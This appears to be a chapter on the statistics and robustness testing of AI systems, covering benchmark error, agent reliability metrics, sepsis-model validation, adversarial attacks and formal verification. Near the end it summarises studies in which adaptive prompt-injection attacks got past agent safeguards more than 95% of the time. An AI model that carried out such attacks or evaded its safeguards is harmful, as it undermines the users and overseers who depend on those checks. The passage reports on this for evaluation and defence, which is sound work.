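The standard error for generalised accuracy stays above 2.8 points however often the evaluators rerun the 200 items. They can halve it by running 1,000 different items once each instead of 200 items five times. Reruns are worthwhile mainly when new items are expensive or when the claim is about consistency, as in claim (c).

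A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Miller advises evaluators against lowering it to remove this randomness unless the system will run at that temperature in use. In a true-or-false test where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, a temperature of zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each item. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which rerunning the items cannot reduce.

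### What a statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple GLMM gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty gives the log-odds of a correct answer, where 0 means a 50% chance. A system of ability 2 has log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance, on a question of difficulty 0, and log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance, on a question of difficulty 4. The model is "mixed" because it estimates some quantities separately, such as each system's ability, and treats others, such as the difficulties, as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve. It uses the results on every question to estimate the spread of difficulty.

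Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (assorted reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, well-specified GLMMs gave similar accuracy estimates to plain averages, but with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. The usual shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, so it is risky to choose a supplier from a league table.

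The GLMMs also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but their performance varied more across the table questions than across the fallacy questions.

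The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A simple GLMM assumes that ability and difficulty combine in the same way for every system and question, and that difficulties follow the chosen distribution. The 200 items in the earlier example fall into three clumps, which a bell curve describes badly. NIST says that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and they should, because the choice of method can change how strong a finding looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers of scientific papers and found that GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer differed in factual correctness. A paired analysis put the chance of so large a difference arising by luck at 4.6%, and a GLMM put it below 0.1%. The researchers attribute this to the GLMM's greater sensitivity. That is plausible, but a reader who saw only the GLMM figure would not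 know that the paired analysis had found a borderline result.

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software takes a related approach to data with several layers, such as repeated runs of each question and questions grouped by subject. For a council with one system and one set of letters, simple averages are usually enough.

### Comparing results on the same letters

Under claim (b), typing errors and rewording may lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The council runs 1,000 letters through the sorter, alters them without changing their correct labels, and runs them again. The sorter gets 930 right the first time and 900 the second, a drop of 3 points.

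If the council treats these as two unrelated tests, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. Because both runs used the same letters, it can get a narrower interval from a paired comparison, in which each letter scores +1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 if nothing changed. Here, 45 letters went from right to wrong and 15 went from wrong to right.

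- The average score is (45 − 15)/1,000 = 0.03, the same 3-point drop.
- The variance of the scores is (45 + 15)/1,000 − 0.03² = 0.0591.
- The standard error is √(0.0591/1,000) = 0.0077, or 0.77 points.
- The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 0.77, or about 1.5 to 4.5 points.

The pass mark of 2 lies inside this interval, so the test neither supports nor refutes the claim. If the contract requires the supplier to show that the claim holds, the sorter isn't ready, and somebody has to pay to test more letters.

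Miller gives a formula for how many letters to test. If the true drop is 3 points, it is 1 point above the pass mark. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the council needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0591/0.01², or about 4,600 letters. Claim (b) also requires claim (a) to hold for the altered letters. Only about 50 of the 1,000 are urgent, and even finding no misses among those 50 would show only that the miss rate is below about 5.8%, well above the 1% that claim (a) requires.

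Rerunning a benchmark helps more when comparing two models on the same questions than when measuring a single model's score. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing their results removes much of the variance between questions. It doesn't remove the randomness in the models' answers, which averaging over reruns reduces. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 percentage points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

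### When the sums go wrong

These calculations can be correct and still mislead, probably most often because the items aren't independent. Suppose the 299 urgent letters come in groups of about ten, each group based on one charity's template. If the sorter reads one letter in a group correctly, it will probably read the others correctly too. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation within groups. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 299 letters then give about as much information as 157 independent ones, and a run with no errors supports a bound of about 1.9% instead of 1%. Kaur warns that this adjustment is approximate and recommends modelling the dependence itself. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times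 the naive one. Making five altered versions of each letter doesn't give the council more independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this problem by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

A report also has to state what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's document on its Claude 2 model, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document gave results only by prompt. Users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from those figures.

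Mistakes by whoever marks the answers affect every item. If the staff who check the sorter's work overlook one miss in five, finding no misses in 299 letters shows only that the true miss rate is below 1.25%. To show that it is below 1%, the council needs 373 letters with no misses found. Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that intervals which ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions become less reliable as the number of items grows, because the intervals narrow but the judge's error doesn't shrink. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that allows for the judge's error rates. The test performed clearly worse with estimated rates than it would have with the exact ones.

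Testing more sorters raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If ten suppliers each offer a sorter with a 1% miss rate and the council tests each on 299 letters, there is a 40% chance that at least one sorter will show no misses. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% risk by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 letters per supplier. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this correction to the main tests and labels the others exploratory. The council doesn't need a correction when one sorter must pass the tests for all four claims, because each added requirement makes a wrongful acceptance less likely.

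Stopping when the result looks good also raises the risk of error. Suppose the council tests 299 letters, finds one miss, and decides to continue to 473 because the larger plan allows one. Under either plan alone, a sorter with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of passing, but switching plans gives it two ways to pass and raises that chance to 7.6%. More frequent checks raise the risk further. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated tests in which six equally good models were checked 200 times, and methods with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly ranked them in 30% to 51% of runs. A method designed for repeated checking did so in 1.6%. Such methods use a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a series of intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

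Bayesian methods, which update a starting belief as results come in, offer another way to stop a test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that their conclusions are valid whatever the stopping rule, provided that the system doesn't change during the test and the evaluators don't pick items in response to earlier results. The order of the items also matters, and Inspect, a widely used testing tool, doesn't shuffle them by default. Even when these conditions hold, a Bayesian conclusion doesn't by itself limit how often bad systems pass, so a council that wants such a limit has to check separately that the test meets it.

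No sample-size formula can correct for a sample that doesn't resemble the system's use. Suppose 30% of urgent letters are handwritten, the sorter misses 5% of those and none of the typed ones, and the council tests only typed letters. The sorter's true miss rate is 1.5%, but it will pass any test of typed letters, however large. Kaur compared two suites of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users, and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The suites' prompts may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

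## Testing robustness to ordinary changes in inputs and conditions

To test claim (b), the council compares the sorter's accuracy on 1,000 letters with its accuracy on altered copies of the same letters. Whoever makes the copies must decide what to change, by how much, and whether the original label is still correct. Ordinary changes happen without anyone trying to fool the system, such as hurried typing or a smeared camera lens, and deliberate attacks need different tests.

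### From an expected change to a test item

Testers start by listing the changes the system will meet in use. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Working top-down, testers divide the intended use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a driving system. Working bottom-up, they start from failures in the field. The council would think of typing errors and crooked scans, but it might learn only from a complaint that people photograph their letters with a thumb over the last line.

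The testers then turn each change into a perturbation, a controlled version of the change that they can apply to any item at several levels of severity. The examples below include a software agent, a language model that acts through tools such as databases and web browsers.

| System | Change expected in use | Perturbation | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole program | Camera out of focus | Blur the photograph | Barely visible | Mole's edge hard to see |
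| Mole program | Dim light | Darken it and add random noise | Slight grain | Heavy grain |
| Letter sorter | Hurried typing | Swap neighbouring characters | One word in 50 | One word in 10 |
| Letter sorter | Different wording | Paraphrase | A few synonyms | Whole letter rewritten |
| Agent | Unreliable tools | Make tool calls time out | One call in 50 | One call in five |
| Agent | Updated database | Rename fields, change date formats | One field | Every field and date |

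Testing at several levels of misspelling is better than testing at one, because systems often fail suddenly as inputs get worse. A sorter that loses no accuracy when one word in 50 is misspelled might be useless when one in 10 is. The council needs to know the misspelling rate at which the sorter fails and how much of its post is that bad.

Next, someone who hasn't seen the original label reads and labels each altered letter. If the new label differs from the old one, the testers correct the label or discard the letter, and report how many letters they discarded. If the reader can't make out the letter at all, the right behaviour for the system may be to pass it to a clerk, and the testers have to state this in the claim. Under ISO's draft, handing over to a human operator is one way for a system to be robust.

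The testers then run the clean and altered versions through the same system and either measure the drop in accuracy or count how many outputs changed. Counting changes doesn't require correct labels, so the council could do it with a whole month's post. But the testers still need the accuracy figures, because a program that gives every letter the same label would show no changes. They also need the count, because accuracy can miss changes that cancel out. If typing errors turn 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 100 people's letters went to a different queue.

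### The worst condition and the worst subgroup

Suppose a fifth of the council's letters arrive on paper and the rest by email, and the trial produces these accuracy figures:

| Condition | All letters | Email | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.0% | 96% | 91% |
| Few typing errors | 94.8% | 96% | 90% |
| Rewording | 94.0% | 95% | 90% |
| Many typing errors | 91.0% | 94% | 79% |

Accuracy falls by an average of 1.7 points across the three kinds of alteration, which is within the 2-point limit. It falls by 4 points with many typing errors, and by 12 points for paper letters with many typing errors. A supplier could truthfully report the 1.7-point average and leave out the 12-point fall, so the claim should specify beforehand whether the limit applies to the average, to each condition, or to each condition within each group of letters.

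The worst figure is the one most likely to be partly due to chance. If a trial produced 20 figures, each from 200 letters, and the sorter's true accuracy was 91% in every case, the lowest figure would typically be almost 4 points too low by chance alone. The council should therefore repeat the test that gave the worst result on new letters before it rejects the sorter. ISO's draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes, such as a misspelled letter on a crooked scan, because two changes that do little harm separately may do a lot together.

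### Testing agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough published test of this kind for agents. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

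Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with the temperature at zero where the team could set it. The team then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a real user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In another test, the team's software injected a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Over half of these faults were time-outs or server errors, and a few were empty or garbled replies. In a third test, the software changed the format of data but not its content. For example, it changed a flight's departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and renamed its field. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

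From these data the team calculated twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs' action sequences |
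| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure |
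| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where there were any |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which is measured by the Brier score. The team left safety out because averaging it in would hide rare disasters.

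The robustness ratio, an agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, makes strong and weak agents comparable. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 50% to 45% both score 0.9, though the first lost 9 points and the second 5. An agent that solves 10% of tasks with or without faults scores a perfect 1, so the ratio means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

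The outcome consistency score distinguishes between agents with equal accuracy. For example, two agents might each solve 80% of ten tasks on average. The first always solves the same eight and fails the other two, so p, its probability of solving a task, is always 1 or 0. This makes (2p − 1)² equal to 1 for every task, and the score is 1. The second solves each task 80% of the time, which gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 for every task. A business could use the first agent for the eight tasks it can do and give the other two to staff, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

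With only five runs, though, the score tends to be too high. The second agent would succeed in all five runs on about a third of its tasks, which would count as perfectly consistent, and its expected score would be 0.49 instead of 0.36. The formula doesn't correct for this, so the published scores probably make erratic agents look steadier than they are.

Across two years of models, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and even when agents used much the same actions in every run, they often took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved, especially in Claude models, but on GAIA the newer models were no better at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most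 common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many did worse when requests were paraphrased, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads a request in τ-bench still has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas on the open web it can start an entirely different search. This is plausible but hard to confirm from two benchmarks that differ in many other ways.

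The team acknowledges that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. They relied on a language model to judge safety, and they consider their choice of metrics partly subjective. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are in use. The small size of τ-bench seems at least as serious a limitation. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between models there mean little. The overall finding is more secure than any ranking because it rests on a pattern across 15 models.

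### When the real world changes: the Epic sepsis model

Testers make perturbations by editing items they already have. A distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use, can involve inputs that editing can't produce. ISO's draft gives the example of a German speech recogniser. Testers can add background noise, which is part of the intended use, to existing recordings, but they need Austrian speakers to test it on Austrian German, which is outside the intended use. Even a different mix of familiar inputs can matter, as when a system built for equal numbers of men and women is used on a group that is 80% men.

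The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, is a well-known case of a system doing worse than its maker reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient's risk every few minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, and which would be 0.5 for random scores. The model's AUC was 0.63, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

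Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to measure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. The 2021 result therefore reflects this difference in method as well as any distribution shift.

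Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing of a model's scores matters. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 with only those from before staff had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model uses treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. It also had less data early in a stay, which may explain some of the fall in AUC.

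Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own records. The AUC rose at every site. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. But to catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more cases. Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a stay is harder to predict. Live alerts may also have inflated the results, since a doctor who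 responds to an alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics helps the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that problem by studying the second version at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran silently. This was the general version, without local tuning. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86. When they instead asked at each hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Their results by age show why subgroups matter:

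| Age | Sepsis cases | Cases missed | False alarms among patients without sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 65% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 41% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 33% | 32% | 0.75 |
| All | 1,049 | 38% | 12% | 0.86 |

The worst subgroup depends on the measure. The oldest patients, who had more than half of all the cases, have the lowest AUC, but the youngest, who have the highest AUC, do worst on missed cases. Anyone who names a worst subgroup must therefore state the measure, which should be the one closest to the harm. A hospital worried about missed sepsis in young adults needs to know about the missed cases in that group, which their AUC of 0.87 doesn't show.

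Other sepsis alerts also vary in the share of cases they catch. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites earlier evaluations of emergency-department alerts that caught from 10% to 100% of cases. Some of that range must come from different thresholds and definitions, but a hospital would still struggle to predict its own result from another hospital's.

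### Do artificial tests predict real shifts?

Testers could save a lot of money if a model's performance on artificially corrupted images predicted its performance in real adverse conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' performance on images with artificial defects, such as noise and blur, with their performance on ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The two correlated very strongly, and performance on the worst artificial defect predicted the real results even better than the average across defects did. The paper concludes that testers don't need to collect images of real adverse conditions.

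*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites mixed evidence. Robustness to artificial blur predicted robustness to real blur well, but in other experiments robustness to the usual artificial defects didn't correlate with robustness to natural ones. In the paper's own experiments, some selections of artificial defects predicted natural robustness much better than others, so a poor result for one standard set doesn't rule out testing with artificial defects.

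The disagreement may come partly from the choice of measure. Better models tend to do better on everything, so their scores on any two hard tests will usually correlate, even if the tests have little in common. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accounts for this by calculating "effective robustness", which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. It then correlates this measure across artificial and natural shifts. This is a stricter test than the 2025 study's correlation of raw performance, and closer to what a buyer needs to know when choosing between two models with the same ordinary accuracy.

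Artificial tests seem reliable for the specific defect they imitate, so a program for assessing moles that fails on blurred photographs will very probably fail in clinics with bad cameras. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that a program will work in a new hospital, where patients, record-keeping and staff habits may all differ at once. Someone had to test on Emory's own data to learn that it needed a threshold of 37, because adding noise to Michigan's patient records would not have revealed this.

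### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is the nearest thing to an international rulebook for these tests. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), surveys existing methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft. National standards bodies finished voting on it by 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, but ISO's catalogue still lists it as under development, so its wording may change.

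The draft requires organisations to define the intended use, list the perturbations, and set and justify a threshold before testing. When a test measures a drop in performance, the system counts as robust if the drop stays below the threshold. When a test checks for a specific response, such as whether a typing error changes the output, the threshold applies to the share of test items that fail. The draft recommends some of the more mathematical measures, such as the curvature of a network's outputs, only for comparing models, not for deciding whether one is good enough.

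It contains no numerical thresholds, so it allows an easy test, as NIST's draft framework does, but it adds a written record that an auditor can check. If a supplier to the council listed typing errors but not crooked scans, the auditor could ask why.

### How these tests go wrong

Paraphrasing a question to test robustness can change the task. One sample question from Rabanser and colleagues asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps of the reasoning. Easier paraphrases like this hide a loss of robustness, while vague ones exaggerate it. The team told GPT-4o to preserve all the information when paraphrasing, but the only later checks they describe removed stray formatting and very short outputs. If people compared even a random sample of paraphrases with the originals, it would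 show how common the problem is.

A test can also be too easy to tell systems apart (a ceiling effect). Rabanser and colleagues report this for tool faults and changed formats, and note that they left out many real disruptions, such as new versions of a tool's interface. Scores on faults may also have been high because the test software itself handled most of the faults. In the published pseudocode, it tries up to three times to recover from each injected fault, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing an error to the agent. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the real code works the same way, agents saw errors in about 2% of calls instead of 20%, and an agent making 20 calls per task would see an error in about a third of its tasks instead of nearly all of them. Testers can avoid a ceiling effect by raising the severity until at least some systems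 fail.

The hardest problem for an outsider to detect is that the developer trained the model on the same perturbations used in the test. Adding noise and blur to training images is a common and sensible way to improve a model, but a good score on that noise then shows mainly that the training worked, and the model may still fail on a kind of defect that was not in its training data. ISO's draft asks for test data that are independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical. In perturbation tests, the kinds of change must be independent as well as the items. The council could keep one or two kinds secret from its supplier, such as coffee stains or text from a different scanner, and compare the drop in score on those with the drop on the kinds it announced.

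## Testing robustness to deliberate attack, and proving it

Suppose an unusual phrase makes the letter sorter label any routine letter as urgent. If the phrase turns up by chance in one letter in a million, the council will receive it about once every four years, and ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it. But a claims company that discovers the phrase can put it in every letter it sends. The council's accuracy figures would still be correct as averages over ordinary post, but they don't apply to letters chosen because the sorter gets them wrong.

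A run of 299 letters without a miss doesn't establish any limit on what an attacker can achieve, because the calculation assumes that nobody picked the letters to cause failures. Evaluators have to find out whether an attacker could cause a failure and how much effort it would take to find one.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model states what evaluators assume about an attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, divides its threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The council's might read:

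- Goal: a claims company wants its clients' routine letters to reach the urgent queue.
- Knowledge: it knows that the council uses a language model, but not which one.
- Capabilities: it can send 500 trial letters, see how quickly each gets a reply, and change the wording as long as a clerk would still consider the letter routine.

Each assumption can determine the result. The web-agent study tests one attacker who doesn't know the defence and another who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, adjusting the attack each time. A system may stop the first attacker but not the second, so a claim that it resists attack means little without a description of the attacker.

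For images, researchers usually express the attacker's capabilities as a distance. A classifier F is locally robust at an input x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This means that every input within distance ε of x gives the same output as x. Two common measures of distance are L∞, the largest change to any single colour value in the image, and L2, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Researchers usually scale colour values from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight steps.

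### Attacks and proofs bound the truth from two sides

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly both as they are and after every permitted change. Nobody can measure it by trying every change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move up to eight steps either way, there are about 17 to the power of 3,072 versions of the image.

If an attacker finds a permitted change to an image that alters the model's label, the model is certainly not robust on that image. If the attacker finds none, a better attacker still might. The share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A mathematical proof can show that no permitted change alters the label, so the share of images with both a correct label and such a proof is a lower bound.

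Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report figures for both bounds in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The figures come from networks trained to make proofs easier and tested on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A leading verification program ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

| Network and L∞ limit | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
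|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% and 72.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% and 74.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% and 36.8% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% and 35.9% |

At 2/255 the standard network has the higher proved figure, but the wide one may still be more robust, so a buyer who compared only the proved figures could choose the less robust network.

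### How published defences fell

The usual way to attack an image classifier is to calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error, and then change the image in many small steps in the direction that raises the error fastest. In the 2010s researchers published many defences that stopped such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness, but inputs that fooled the classifier still existed. Attacks designed around each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

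The defences' inventors had mostly tested them with attacks designed for undefended models. After 2018 more inventors tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the inventors had attempted adaptive tests. Inventors want their defence to work, so they can easily stop attacking it once it seems to.

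*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) offered a partial remedy called AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Against one defence, the classifier's accuracy was 49%, 53%, 79% and 89% under the four attacks separately, and 48% under the whole suite. A researcher who tried only the weakest attack could have unknowingly overstated the classifier's robustness.

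Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In an earlier large study, AutoAttack had produced lower robustness figures than the original publications for almost all the defences tested. Because developers might design defences specifically to beat AutoAttack, the team also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

Attacks adapted to a specific defence still change the rankings. In RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2024 model leads with 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% under the best known attack. Another 2024 entry, which adds an extra step to a similar model, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack. That would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the extra step cut its accuracy to 73.1%. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, RobustBench lists 44.8% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under the adapted attack for a model with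 the same step, which again removed the apparent gain over the leading model.

These figures are all upper bounds, and the leaderboard has no column for proofs. The proved 35.5% in the earlier table belongs to a different network, so it does not show how far the leader's true figure lies below 73.7%.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the test is too hard because, at 8/255, AutoAttack alters images so much that even simple detectors can catch almost all of them, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This criticism of the threat model is fair if the deployed system includes a detector. But the detector is then part of the defence, and an attacker who knows about it will try to produce images that it misses. Detection rates measured on AutoAttack's images don't show whether such an attacker would succeed.

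Evaluators therefore have to test a defence against someone who knows how it works and is trying to defeat it. A standard suite of attacks is a useful minimum, since a defence that fails it needs no further testing, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. When such an adaptive attack fails, the evaluators can report who tried, what they knew, and how many hours or queries they used. A buyer can weigh a result like "Two specialists with the full model found nothing in three weeks", though it is still only an upper bound on robustness.

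Safeguards on language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), two safeguards against prompt injection (text that tries to give an AI agent unauthorised instructions) let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the safeguards, more than 95% succeeded, and human testers also got past both safeguards many times. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites one study in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 safeguards and another in which they defeated all eight tested. A supplier who reports a 1% success rate for attacks should therefore expect to be asked whether the attackers knew which safeguard they were attacking.

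### Proof by bounding and branching

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated bound alters the output. Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, is one way to obtain it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main technique of formal verification, bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range each input value can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output.

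A very small network is enough to show the method. Its input x can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The first neuron gives a = ReLU(x) and the second b = ReLU(−x). The network's margin, the correct label's score minus its rival's, is

m = 1.5 − a − b

The label is safe if m stays above zero. The verifier can try to prove this in several ways:

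1. Interval bounds. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This proves nothing, because m might be negative. The bound is loose because it allows a and b to equal 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.
2. Linear bounds. The verifier keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 whatever x is, so m is at least 0.5 and the label is safe.
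3. Branching. The verifier splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then b = 0 and m is at least 0.5. If x is negative, then a = 0 and m is again at least 0.5. Even interval bounds now prove the property, since it holds in both cases.

In practice, verifiers start with linear bounds and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. If the network isn't robust, the search may find a counterexample, an input that changes the label. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

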